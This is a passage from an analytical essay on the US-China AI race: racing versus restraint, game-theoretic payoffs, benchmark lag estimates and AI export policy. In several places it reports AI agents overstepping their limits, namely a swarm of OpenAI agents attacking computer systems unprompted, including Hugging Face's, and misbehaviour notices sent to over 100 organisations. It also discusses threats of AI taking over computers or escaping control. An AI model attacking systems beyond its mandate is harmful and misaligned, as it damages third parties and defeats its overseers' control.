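Amodei accepts much of this case but still wants the industry to slow down. His September essay proposes three steps. Each frontier company would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. China limits the second step, because Chinese projects would overtake American companies that slowed down by more than their lead.

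He gives two reasons why that would be a disaster. First, he expects Chinese projects to run the risks of misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues aims its makers didn't intend. He says American companies are carefully preventing those risks. Second, if the Chinese projects avoided misalignment anyway, they would be "in a position to militarily dominate democracies", for example with AI-driven drones.

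Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that America can't simply stop while China continues, but calls the rest of the argument "more asserted than demonstrated". He first asks what China would lead in, since one country could have the best model while the other has better robots, more factories or stronger cyber defences. Bauschard says a gap matters if it changes what one side can do to the other, such as by letting it attack weapons systems in ways the victim can't detect or repair. A high benchmark score also doesn't supply the minerals, factories, engineers and trained units that drones need.

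This is a good objection to treating any lead as decisive, but it is less reassuring about China, which has the larger industrial base. If military power requires both good models and factories, a modest Chinese lead in models might be worth more than an American lead of the same size.

Bauschard also argues that Amodei contradicts himself by fearing that AI may escape human control when he writes about safety, but treating the same systems as obedient tools of the state when he writes about China. Amodei could answer that he covers both cases, since he says China would endanger everyone if it lost control of its AI and dominate everyone if it didn't. His contrast between careless Chinese projects and careful American ones is harder to defend. In his own essay, he describes how a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including Hugging Face's,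 and admits that milder incidents had occurred at Anthropic. Parrack (2026) writes in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations of misbehaviour by its agents.

### Would the first AGI dominate?

As Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say, losing the race to AGI would be much less frightening if the first country to build it couldn't dominate the others, because the losers could resist together and might catch up.

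In one analogy, AI progress is a ladder of capability levels. Advocates of racing seem to assume that some rung gives whoever reaches it power over everyone on the rung below. It is at least as plausible that no single rung does, and that a competitor at level 30 would dominate a rival at level 15 but not one at level 29. In that case, winning requires a large lead, and arriving first matters only if it produces one.

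Katzke and Futerman reach a similar conclusion from the military side. If AI improved military power gradually, others could keep up, or see the danger coming and interfere. So a decisive advantage requires a leap that is very sudden and big enough to defeat nuclear deterrence. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, thinks countermeasures could protect a deterrent even against superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues are less confident, and compare such speculation to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them.

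The best argument that a small lead could become a large one is that AI can speed up its own development. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, two philosophers, think the world will probably make a century's worth of technological progress in a decade unless countries agree to slow down. At that speed, a six-month lead would equal five years at the old pace, slightly longer than America's monopoly on the atomic bomb. Computing power could widen the lead further. Parrack estimates that America has about nine times as much AI compute as China, and that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times as much as a Chinese counterpart. Since researchers can't run everything in parallel, he thinks the lab's advantage might make its research about 1.9 times as fast when their models are equally good. After a year at that rate, the American lab would have done almost 23 months' worth of its competitor's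 research, adding about 11 months to its lead.

That calculation holds only if nothing leaks, and a great deal probably would. Competitors can train their own models on the outputs of a better one (distillation), and catching up with the frontier is usually easier than advancing it. They can also steal the weights. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a five-level security scale whose fifth level would stop a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. AI companies are generally thought to be at level two or three, and no quick fix would get them to four or five within a few months. Parrack, who believes in the American advantage, concedes that China could wipe out much or all of the research lead overnight. China couldn't steal the computing power so easily, so even with equally good models, America could run about nine times as many AI workers.

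Physical bottlenecks would also slow the winner down. Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who studied how earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity changed warfare, doubt that a country could quickly turn advances in AI into military dominance. In their view, an army's strength depends mainly on how many of the most important weapons it has, and robotics has progressed too slowly for AI to mass-produce them soon. A superintelligence might design better factories, but it would still have to build them unless it could win with software alone, for instance by disabling the enemy's networks. Cyberattack is therefore the most likely route to a sudden advantage, though the defender would also have AI.

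David Sacks, by contrast, argued in an August 2025 post on X that the best models performed about equally well and their makers kept overtaking one another. In a rapid take-off, he wrote, the leading model would have improved itself and left the others behind. He called the close competition a "Goldilocks" situation, and it has continued through the first few months of the 2026 acceleration. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei's estimate from November that America's frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

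This is evidence against a runaway winner, though it comes from the start of the feedback loop, when any effect on the gaps would be small. It is also stronger evidence against a runaway company than against a runaway country. Five American labs could reach AGI within a few weeks of one another while China was still a year away. But the American government would then have to take control of their systems, or persuade the companies to cooperate, before it could dominate anyone.

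A rival that saw itself falling behind could try to sabotage the leader. In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed that the great powers deter one another from building superintelligence by threatening to sabotage any project that came close, starting with covert operations and cyberattacks and keeping missiles as a last resort. Schmidt and Wang had both urged America to win, so it is unusual for them to argue that nobody would be allowed to. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the arrangement would last. They argue that better algorithms would eventually make huge data centres unnecessary, and that if developers learned to keep out spies and hackers, missiles would be the only option left. But for a few crucial years, even an unreliable threat of sabotage could cause a leader to lose its lead.

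Finally, the rapid progress that would give a country its advantage might also leave no one in control of the AI, in which case the country would not have won. If AI improves so fast that nobody can match it, its developers have little time to check what it is doing.

A decisive advantage seems possible but far from automatic. It would take a fast feedback loop, much better security than the labs have, a way to overcome nuclear weapons, and control of the AI throughout. No evidence so far rules out that combination, but none suggests that reaching AGI first would be enough on its own.

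### When racing is itself a danger

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum present their argument as a series of changes to a simple game in which two countries each choose whether to race. Each outcome is assigned a number for how good it is for each country, but only the order of the numbers is meant to be meaningful.

| What the countries believe | Neither races | It races alone | Only the rival races | Both race |
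|---|---|---|---|---|
| The advocates' view | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| A mutual race is very dangerous | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Arriving first may not bring domination | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Cooperation brings benefits of its own | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

The advocates see the game as a prisoner's dilemma. Making the mutual race more dangerous doesn't change this. Racing still gives a country a payoff of 4 rather than 3 if its rival holds back, and 1 rather than 0 if its rival races. Each country therefore still has reason to race, though the outcome when both race is now worse.

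The game begins to change when the value of racing alone falls from 4 to 3, because a country then gains nothing by racing against a rival that holds back. Racing is still the safer choice, since it does no worse in that case and better if the rival races. Both sides have a positive reason for restraint only in the last row, where the game becomes a stag hunt.

An advocate of racing can fairly object that the last step assumes cooperation would work, which is what the advocate doubts. But a country that races alone may also lose control of its AI. If that risk lowers the value of racing alone below 3, the game is already a stag hunt, without any extra benefit from cooperation. So for restraint to be attractive, racing has to be dangerous for the winner too, not only when both countries race.

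How much trust a stag hunt requires depends on the payoffs, if they are taken literally. With the numbers in the last row, a country should hold back if it thinks there is at least a one-in-three chance that its rival will. Katzke and Futerman use a similar game in which mutual restraint is worth 10, racing alone 2, a mutual race 1 and being the only one to hold back 0, so a one-in-nine chance is enough. They add that their conclusion holds even if states only mildly prefer mutual restraint. The game would still be a stag hunt in that case, but holding back would require much more trust. If mutual restraint were worth 2.1 instead of 10, each country would have to be about 91% sure that the other would hold back.

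### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman grant the advocates' assumptions that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. They argue that anyone who believes this should be afraid to race.

If China believes that an American project would leave it defenceless, it has a strong reason to interfere. It can steal the technology, as the Soviet Union did with the Manhattan Project, and then America loses its lead. If American security prevents this, China's remaining option is to attack the project, perhaps with a limited strike on data centres or chip factories that it hopes won't start a nuclear war. In one war game about a race to very advanced AI, players who had fallen behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict with the leader.

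Katzke and Futerman consider three reasons China might not attack, and think all of them fail. China might not have grasped the importance of superintelligence, but then America wouldn't need to race. America might try to conceal its progress, but the project would be too big to hide. Or China might hold off because it thought it could win, but that would require a close race, in which America would have no time to spare for safety.

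Their argument about awareness is too simple. A government can think superintelligence likely enough to spend billions on it without being sure enough to bomb a nuclear power. Rendall and colleagues raise the same objection to their own side. They say policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and that it is hard to imagine a country risking nuclear war over data centres that look harmless. But they add that America risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and that a visible intelligence explosion might change minds in Beijing. So an attack seems unlikely early in a race and more likely near the end, when the stakes are clearest and the leader is in the greatest hurry.

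Whoever controlled a superintelligence, whether a company, a project leader or part of the security establishment, would have the same advantage over other Americans as over China. Katzke and Futerman think this would make a coup much easier. Advocates who want America to win because it is a democracy therefore need to explain how it would stay democratic.

### Three risks, and what advocates reply

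Rendall and colleagues, two of whom also wrote *Against racing to AGI*, name three dangers in a race between the superpowers: America might lose, the race might cause a war, or humanity might lose control of AI altogether.

A country used to being ahead can easily overlook the possibility of losing. If China isn't racing to AGI now, an American sprint could prompt it to start, and the United States might then lose a race in which it had a comfortable lead.

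Rendall and colleagues worry less about a planned attack than about a war that starts through confusion. Faster weapons leave less time to think in a crisis. Because AI capability is hard to measure, both sides might expect to win, or one might enter a confrontation without knowing that hackers had already crippled its systems. Much of the world's supply of advanced chips comes from Taiwan, which China claims, so a race would add to the tension in an already dangerous place. Bauschard cites a 2025 analysis warning that Beijing might move against Taiwan if it believed American companies were close to AGI. China could see an overwhelming American lead as a sign that it was running out of time to act.

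Loss of control is the risk with no precedent in earlier arms races. In the 2023 survey, 40% of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm like OpenAI's, more capable but similarly flawed, could take over computers across the whole internet.

One reply from advocates is that safety researchers need powerful models, both to study and to help with the work, so slowing down would delay safety research too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that if a race doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long with each generation of models before the next one replaces it. Amodei's view of a pause supports their answer. He thinks it made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for anyone to learn much about the dangers from them, but that by 2026 they had become "an almost endless gold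 mine of insight" and the constraint on researchers was time.

Aschenbrenner offers the most attractive reply, which is that a country far enough ahead can stop to fix problems without losing its lead. He argues that America should build a "healthy lead", use part of it to work on safety during the intelligence explosion, and negotiate international rules from a position of strength. Anthropic's case for a bigger lead is similar, and Amodei also made it in an interview with ChinaTalk.

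Rendall and colleagues object that a lead allows a country to be cautious but doesn't ensure that it will be. Aschenbrenner assumes that China won't attack while America builds its lead, that Beijing will then accept American terms, and that Washington will want to use the lead for safety. Rendall and colleagues see little sign that the Trump administration wants to do this.

America's lead may also be too short to give it the time it needs for safety. Amodei writes that an extra year or two, well used, could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. But he later estimates that America is rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of China, so using the whole lead would provide barely one extra year at best. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, longer than any plausible lead.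 He thinks America should pause, try hard to negotiate a slowdown with China, and resume only if that fails, going as slowly as it can without losing.

### The strategy that follows

A government that accepts this definition should concentrate its computing power, limit its rival's access to chips and resist delay. The congressional commission's proposal for a new Manhattan Project is the clearest example of concentrating computing power. It would devote more chips to a single effort and could make secrets easier to protect. But it would also give an enemy a single target to attack, as Katzke and Futerman point out, and give whoever ran it a great deal of power.

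Denial has wider support, including among people who want to slow down. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, said access to advanced chips and the tools to make them was the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. The timing of AGI matters especially if winning means reaching it first. Amodei argued in January that China was several years behind in making frontier chips in quantity, and that the critical period would probably fall within those years. If he is right, the controls need to work only for those years. But if AGI takes 20 years, they may just give China time to build its own industry.

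A country can try to hold its rival back and negotiate with it at the same time, but denying it technology makes an agreement harder to reach. In the same September essay that proposed global coordination, Amodei asked Washington to stop sales of powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to foreign data centres. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reported that China's commerce ministry condemned the essay.

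Defining winning as reaching AGI first is a reason to oppose delay only if delay could make America lose the race. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, assumes that it could. Parrack thinks America can slow its research without losing, because its main advantage is a lead of several years in computing power, which it would keep while it improved its safety and security. He suggests that it could set its research spending at twice China's and still have plenty left. The companies' unplanned pauses and cancelled releases also show that haste can cause delays. Parrack's argument is persuasive as long as the chip controls hold and compute remains the main constraint, but it would weaken if a Chinese lab found a much more efficient method.

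This definition justifies more risk than any of the others, because it can make defeat look as bad as extinction. Katzke and Futerman give an example in which America sees a 10% chance of losing control of the superintelligence it is about to build, and a 20% chance that China will build one if America doesn't. If America regards Chinese domination as no better than human extinction, it should go ahead. By the same logic, it would accept any risk below 20%, or almost any risk if it were certain that China would build one. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang feared that officials would reason this way and tolerate a double-digit chance of losing control.

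Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent came close to this view in September, when he said that "nothing else would matter" if China pulled away, according to *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win The AI* (2026). That is true only if pulling away means domination. In the earlier example of two countries deciding whether to hurry, the acceptable chance of disaster was 30% when the winner was sure to dominate. If the winner has only a one-in-four chance of dominating and otherwise gains a share of the market, the acceptable chance of disaster drops to about 10%.

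## Winning as leading on frontier benchmarks

Many people treat a lead in AI as victory in itself, while those racing to AGI see it only as a means of getting there first. Under the first definition, the United States is winning as long as its best model is better than China's best by some agreed margin. Anthropic has given the most precise version of this definition, a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028.

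Researchers test every important model within days of its release, but they don't all measure the same things. In spring 2026, organisations that had compared similar models gave very different accounts of the gap between American and Chinese AI. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) put it at 2.7% and called it "effectively closed". CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind. Epoch AI, a research group, calculated that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023.

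### Which answer people prefer

Stanford took its figures from Arena, a website where people enter a request, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Arena converts the votes into ratings like those used in chess. In March 2026 the top-rated American model was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, at 1,503, and the top-rated Chinese model was ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, at 1,464.

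On a scale like this, only the difference between two ratings matters. If the difference is *d* points, the higher-rated model should win a share of the votes equal to 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)). A 39-point lead gives an expected share of about 56%. In February 2025, when DeepSeek-R1 was 5 points behind OpenAI's o1, the American model's expected share was about 51%.

The 2.7% gap is 39 divided by 1,464, and it means very little because the zero of the scale is arbitrary. If Arena added 1,000 points to every rating, Claude would still win 56% of the votes, but the gap would shrink to 1.6%. If Arena subtracted 1,000, the gap would grow to 8.4%. Stanford HAI reports the 49-point gap between the best closed model and the best open-weight one as 3.3% in its summary and 3.4% in its main text, apparently because one calculation divides by the higher rating and the other by the lower.

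A customer choosing a chatbot could reasonably ignore a 56–44 split in votes. The gaps between the American companies were about as large, and OpenAI, at 1,481, was closer to ByteDance than to Anthropic. But the votes don't reflect differences in ability that voters don't see. When both models answer an ordinary question well, people choose by taste, even if only one of the models could also do a week's programming.

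Companies can also adapt their models to Arena. Stanford HAI cites a 2025 analysis in which Singh and colleagues argued that developers can distort the ranking by privately testing different versions of a model. They also showed that extra data from Arena-style conversations improves a model's scores on tests derived from Arena.

### Turning test scores into months

CAISI gives models tasks that have right and wrong answers and analyzes the results with item response theory, which psychologists developed to compare students and exam questions. Each model has an ability and each task has a difficulty. The chance of success is 1/(1 + e^−(ability − difficulty)), so it depends only on the difference between the two. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, then rescales them so that a 400-point increase in ability multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by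 ten.

DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. So if DeepSeek V4 Pro has an even chance of solving a task, Opus 4.6 should have a 76% chance and GPT-5.5 a 93% chance. On Arena, Opus 4.6 won only 56% of votes against its closest Chinese competitor.

CAISI estimated the gap in months by finding an American model about as capable as DeepSeek V4, which was GPT-5, then about eight months old. On the tests DeepSeek chose, V4 was about level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which had been out for about two months, so those tests implied a much shorter gap. The results on CAISI's nine tests show why the two estimates differ. The last column follows from CAISI's rule that each of five fields counts equally and the tests within a field share its weight.

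| Test | What the model has to do | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Solve hacking challenges | 71% | 32% | 20% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | Find abstract patterns | 79% | 46% | 20% |
| PortBench (private) | Rewrite programs in another language | 78% | 44% | 10% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fix problems in real software | 81% | 74% | 10% |
| FrontierScience | Answer expert science questions | 79% | 74% | 10% |
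| GPQA-Diamond | Answer graduate science questions | 96% | 90% | 10% |
| Three mathematics contests | Solve school competition problems | 96–100% | 96–97% | 20% in all |

The two models score similarly on the tests in the last four rows, partly because GPT-5.5 has little room left to improve in mathematics. The gap comes mostly from the first three tests, which carry half the weight. They would carry a third if CAISI had weighted all nine equally, though its full calculation also uses some older tests.

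Because PortBench is private, developers can't train on its questions, but outsiders also can't check whether its tasks are fair or typical of programming in general. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which enforces the chip controls, so it has a stake in the results. As precautions, it committed to its tests before seeing any results, gave every model the same budget, and reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it was running the model properly.

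Another objection is that a single number for ability describes an uneven model badly. DeepSeek V4 is near the frontier in mathematics and far behind it in hacking, so an estimated lag of eight months is accurate for neither. CAISI's stated margin of error, 28 points either way, equals only about half a month of progress at the rate American models were improving, while the choice of tests changed the estimated lag by six months.

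The same pattern appeared in the summer. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that this Chinese model, released in June, was about as capable as GPT-5.2 from the previous December. Z.ai had placed it between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, which were much newer than GPT-5.2. GLM-5.2 scored 42% on PortBench, no better than DeepSeek V4. Chinese developers seem to be closer to US developers on well-known tests than on unfamiliar ones, which are probably the better guide to what a model can do in new situations.

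Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many tests into one scale by a similar method. Since 2023, Chinese models have trailed the frontier on this index by 4 to 14 months, and every model at the frontier has been American. This supports CAISI's figure with evidence from outside the government. But even a good index can't measure the lag precisely, because companies release models at intervals. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6 in Epoch AI's data, between GPT-5 (150, released in August 2025) and Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, released in November 2025). Kimi K2.6 was therefore about eight months behind when compared with GPT-5 and about five when compared with Gemini 3 Pro.

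### Kimi K3

On 16 July 2026 Moonshot, a Beijing start-up, announced Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters. It beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Arena's tests of front-end coding, the programming of web pages and other things users see. It also ranked above Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, in the general text ranking, while costing 40% less. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) said that America's "commanding lead in advanced AI is gone", but added that newer American models might restore some of it.

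In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) calculated the gap on two indexes the day after the announcement. Kimi K3 was about a month and a half behind on the testing company Artificial Analysis's index, which gives more than half its weight to agents and short programming tasks. On Epoch's scale, a preliminary calculation put it about five months behind.

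Moonshot had published 35 results of its own, and Kimi K3 beat Fable 5 on 12 of them. Those tests included no advanced mathematics, and Kimi K3 did worse on Epoch's advanced mathematics problems than GPT-5.2 Pro, which was then seven months old. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reported that the model was also much worse than American models at finding ways to attack software. Kimi K3 had caught up in some valuable kinds of programming, but not in general.

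These lags all measure how long ago American models were as good as the best Chinese model is now. scaling01 also estimated the forward-looking gap, which is how long China would need to match the best American model, Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which selected partners had been using since 7 April. The trend in Chinese models suggested a match around March 2027, a delay of 11 months, with a plausible range of about 9 to 14. The forward-looking gap is longer because China has to close it at its own, slower pace of improvement.

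Anthropic's target only makes sense as a forward-looking gap, meaning the time Chinese models will take to match new American ones. In its favourable scenario, American labs release models in 2028 with abilities that Chinese models won't have until 2029 or 2030. In July 2026, America was less than halfway to Anthropic's 12-month minimum by the usual measure, but had almost reached it by the forward-looking one. The forward-looking figure is a forecast, though, because nobody will know the true gap for Mythos Preview until a Chinese model equals it.

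A month's lead is also worth more when AI is improving quickly. According to scaling01, the programming tasks that models can complete have been doubling in length about every four months, measured by the time a human would need. At that rate, a model eight months behind can handle tasks a quarter as long. A model 12 to 24 months ahead could handle tasks 8 to 64 times as long, which might let it replace a team for a month instead of helping an engineer for an afternoon.

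### The gap in late 2026

Published estimates of China's AI shortfall against the US fell for most of the year. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reported that Bloomberg Intelligence put the shortfall at 10% to 15% on average over the year before June, 9% in May and 6% in June. On 9 October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported a new low of around 3%.

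On 27 October Artificial Analysis released a new version of its index. The best American model scored 58 and the best Chinese one 46, or 21% less. The new version raised the weight of tests with unpublished questions or answers from 45% to 60% and added harder tasks in software and science. In a test of independent research, for example, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 63% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 13%. China's reported gap that month was therefore 3% or 21% depending on the measure, even though the models were the same.

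The Chinese technology site Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026) reported that by 8 December Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 and MiniMax-M4 scored 47. Chinese models had dropped out of the top ten. The gap had been 4 points in January, but on an older version of the index, so some of the increase comes from the new tests. The gap later grew from 12 points to 18 on the same tests in little more than a month, because of new American models.

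Converting this to months takes some guesswork. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, puts the gap at up to nine months, and Amodei estimated in November that American companies were rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead. A lead of six months to a year fits the evidence best. America is therefore ahead by this definition, but its lead on released models is probably still short of Anthropic's target.

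The lead could keep growing. Huxiu cites an estimate that OpenAI and Anthropic will each control at least 36 times as much computing power as DeepSeek by the end of 2026, and five times as much as ByteDance's AI team. It also reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's model research in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. But a single release can shrink the lead. Z.ai's GLM-5.4 scored 10 points more than its predecessor, and a similar jump from MiniMax would close more than half the gap.

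Comparing only the best model from each country also leaves out how many companies could produce the next one. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts three American champions with a changing group of dozens of strong Chinese companies. Five of these Chinese companies held places between 12th and 17th on the December list. The number of Chinese competitors doesn't reduce America's lead today, but it means that stopping any one of them wouldn't make the lead safe.

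### What the scores miss

Companies use their best models for some time before the public can. Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview, possibly in an earlier version, from 24 February 2026. Fable 5, which is about as capable on Epoch's scale, reached the public in early June, so public rankings may have been three and a half months behind what Anthropic had. Chinese labs presumably hold unreleased models too, but scaling01 thinks that American labs do much more safety testing before a release, which could make the American lead a month longer than public rankings show.

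Distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one, may make Chinese models look stronger than they are. The trained model gains real abilities, and customers needn't care where they came from. But it may be good mainly at the kinds of task those outputs covered, and its scores are weak evidence that the lab could have made the advance alone. Axios reported that Anthropic had accused Moonshot and other Chinese labs of training on millions of exchanges with American models.

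Since about autumn 2025, Chinese labs had been improving faster than American ones on the Artificial Analysis index, despite having less computing power. scaling01 offers distillation as one explanation. Other possible explanations are that following is easier than leading, that labs practise for well-known tests, and that the fastest-growing labs may have been lucky. Outsiders can't tell how much each contributed. American companies have since made their models harder to copy, according to Huxiu, and the gap has widened. That would be expected if copying mattered a lot, but the Americans also released stronger models in the same weeks, which would have widened the gap anyway.

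### Two strategies from one lead

In May 2026 Anthropic argued for a much longer lead, saying that a close contest pushes companies and governments to skip precautions, while a long lead would give democracies "breathing room" to set rules. Anthropic also thinks it matters who leads, because only 3 of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety test results as of 2025.

David Sacks, by then an outside adviser to the White House, drew the opposite lesson from Kimi K3. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* quotes him complaining that America was "tying itself in knots" with bans on data centres and a push for federal approval of new models. "This is how you lose the AI race," he wrote. Five weeks earlier, Anthropic had proposed giving the government the power to block frontier models that failed independent safety tests. Sacks wanted "permissionless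 innovation", with targeted measures against particular risks.

Sacks's reaction supports half of Anthropic's argument, since a narrower gap did produce pressure against safety rules. But he had recommended the same approach for years, including when the gap was wider. If a narrow gap is a reason to cut regulation, the much wider gap in December should be a reason to allow more, and his argument gives no basis for deciding how large a lead would be enough. Anthropic's position has a similar weakness, because the company wanted tighter chip controls when China was close behind and would presumably want to keep them if China fell back.

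The public rankings Sacks relied on also make cautious companies look weak. scaling01 suspected that American labs were holding back their strongest models in July because of legal uncertainty over the models' ability to help with cyberattacks and weapons. If so, Kimi K3 seemed to catch up partly because its competitors were delaying releases. Sacks could reply that regulation caused the delay, and he'd have a point that the delay hurts sales and prestige. But a company can still use a model for research while testing it. A government that looks only at public rankings may push companies to be less cautious.

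### Do leaders use a lead to be careful?

The best example so far of a useful lead is Mythos Preview. Anthropic gave it only to selected partners in April because it could find and combine software flaws by itself, and the partners used it to repair their own systems. Anthropic reports that Firefox fixed more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. The delay in wider release was useful because no Chinese lab had an equally capable model. If one had published the weights of such a model that month, attackers could have had it as soon as the defenders did.

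The leader can keep a model from the public without losing much of its lead, since research can continue privately. Slowing the research itself shrinks the lead. Suppose America is nine months ahead and both countries are advancing at the same speed. If American labs stop for three months, their lead will fall to six months, and three such pauses would eliminate it. To pause for three months every year without losing ground, they would have to gain three months on China during the other nine. In Anthropic's favourable scenario for 2028, America leads by 12 to 24 months and the lead is still growing, which implies that American labs aren't using all of it to slow down for caution's sake.

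A further difficulty is that companies decide how fast to go, and a national lead of a year over China doesn't protect them from an American competitor a few weeks behind. In March 2026 Anthropic was 39 points ahead of the best Chinese model on Arena, but only 8 ahead of xAI and 9 ahead of Google. In November, Chinese models were already so far behind that none of the leading American companies needed a new model to stay ahead of them, but OpenAI and Google released flagship models on consecutive days and Anthropic released Fable 5.2 the same month.

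At the end of November Amodei announced a six-week pause in pretraining, which shows that a leading company can choose to slow down. But six weeks is a small part of a lead of six months or more, and it is too early to tell whether competitors will do the same. The argument that a lead gives companies time for safety is sound but incomplete, because it also requires American companies to agree to slow down together or the government to make them. Otherwise, a company that slows down loses ground mainly to other American companies.

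This also limits how much risk a benchmark lead can justify. Suppose that hurrying to extend the lead raises this year's chance of disaster from 2% to 4%. If the purpose of the lead is safety, it must reduce the risk in later years by at least two percentage points. It might do so if the labs used the extra months to study their models before building stronger ones, but not if they kept racing one another.

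## Winning as supplying most of the world's AI

Market share usually moves more slowly than a national lead on benchmarks, which can shrink by months with a single release. David Sacks made market share his test of victory while he was Trump's AI adviser. At an Amazon conference in Washington in June 2025, he said that if American technology made up "80 percent of global compute" in five years, "that means that we won", according to MeriTalk. CIO Dive quotes him as saying that if Huawei was everywhere by then, with 80% of the market, "that means we lost".

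Sacks named a measure, a threshold and a date, the middle of 2030. Many outcomes would count as neither victory nor defeat, such as the world buying 60% of its computing power from America and 40% from China. His reasoning came from Silicon Valley, where companies try to make their technology the standard by getting as many people as possible to build on it. He thought Washington's instinct to restrict and control worked against this approach, though he also said America's adversaries shouldn't get its advanced chips.

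Sriram Krishnan, the White House's senior policy adviser on AI, gave a broader version that September. In Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China*, he says America wins if most of the world uses the American stack of chips, models and applications. "The metric is market share," he said. He suggested counting tokens, the words and pieces of words that models read and write, but the tokens that Chinese systems process are hard to count.

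The two officials were measuring different things. If American companies supplied nearly all the chips while most people used Chinese models, America would be winning by Sacks's measure but not by Krishnan's.

### An export programme for the whole stack

The White House still held this goal in 2026, but in vaguer terms. Its AI page, *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*, lists orders as recent as June 2026 and still opens with the Action Plan's prediction about the country with the largest AI ecosystem. "Largest" could mean 80% of the market or 40%. Sacks has shifted his emphasis from market share to the quality of the models, measured as a lead in months. *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China* (Moriarty, 2026) reports that in June 2026, after leaving his White House post, he warned that overregulation could end America's lead of six to nine months.

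Government policy has stayed closer to the original idea. Trump ordered his officials to promote exports of the American stack, and in April 2026 the International Trade Administration, part of the Commerce Department, invited groups of companies to propose complete packages. It had received 78 applications by the end of June, according to its *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). IANS's *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026) reported that this was three times as many as officials had expected, and that some worried they had too few staff for the work.

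Commerce named the first 33 groups on 16 November. As Stan (2026), in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*, explains, each had to offer hardware, data services, models, security and applications together. American diplomats will present the packages to foreign buyers as a "menu". The chosen groups get priority help in dealing with foreign governments, faster export reviews and priority referrals for federal financing. ("SI" is short for "Super Intelligence", the administration's new name for AI. The packages contain existing products, not AI far beyond human ability.)

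From 30 November, companies could also apply for help with a single deal, without supplying every layer of the stack. The concession is sensible because a hospital that wants an American diagnostic tool may not want an American data centre too. But it also means a successful export needn't include the other layers.

Inclusion in the programme doesn't guarantee sales, and some of the sales that follow would have happened anyway. Salesforce, one of the 33, says its technology already supports government work in more than 30 countries. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) argue in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* that the government should treat the programme as economic statecraft rather than a way to approve deals that companies would pursue regardless. The best evidence of success would be buyers who had been about to choose a Chinese supplier and changed their minds, though officials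 will find these buyers much harder to count than packages.

Some of the biggest sales depend more on export permission than on promotion. In November the Commerce Department (2026) announced an agreement that allows companies to export tens of billions of dollars' worth of advanced chips to Qatar. According to Stan (2026), the administration also planned to name more than two dozen "national champions", including Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic, and help them sell abroad.

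### Counting chips, tokens or money

America's share of the world's AI is far larger than China's by some measures and smaller by others. The best figures for computing power are still the estimates from Kahl in late 2025 and Anthropic in May 2026. Kyle Chan of Brookings compared the two countries' downloads and revenue in testimony to Congress in April. *Two Loops* (Luong 2026), a paper for the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, counted the models that developers have derived from Alibaba's Qwen. The News reported on the rankings at OpenRouter, which passes developers' requests to many companies' models and counts the tokens.

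| Measure | Newest figure | Source | Who is ahead | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
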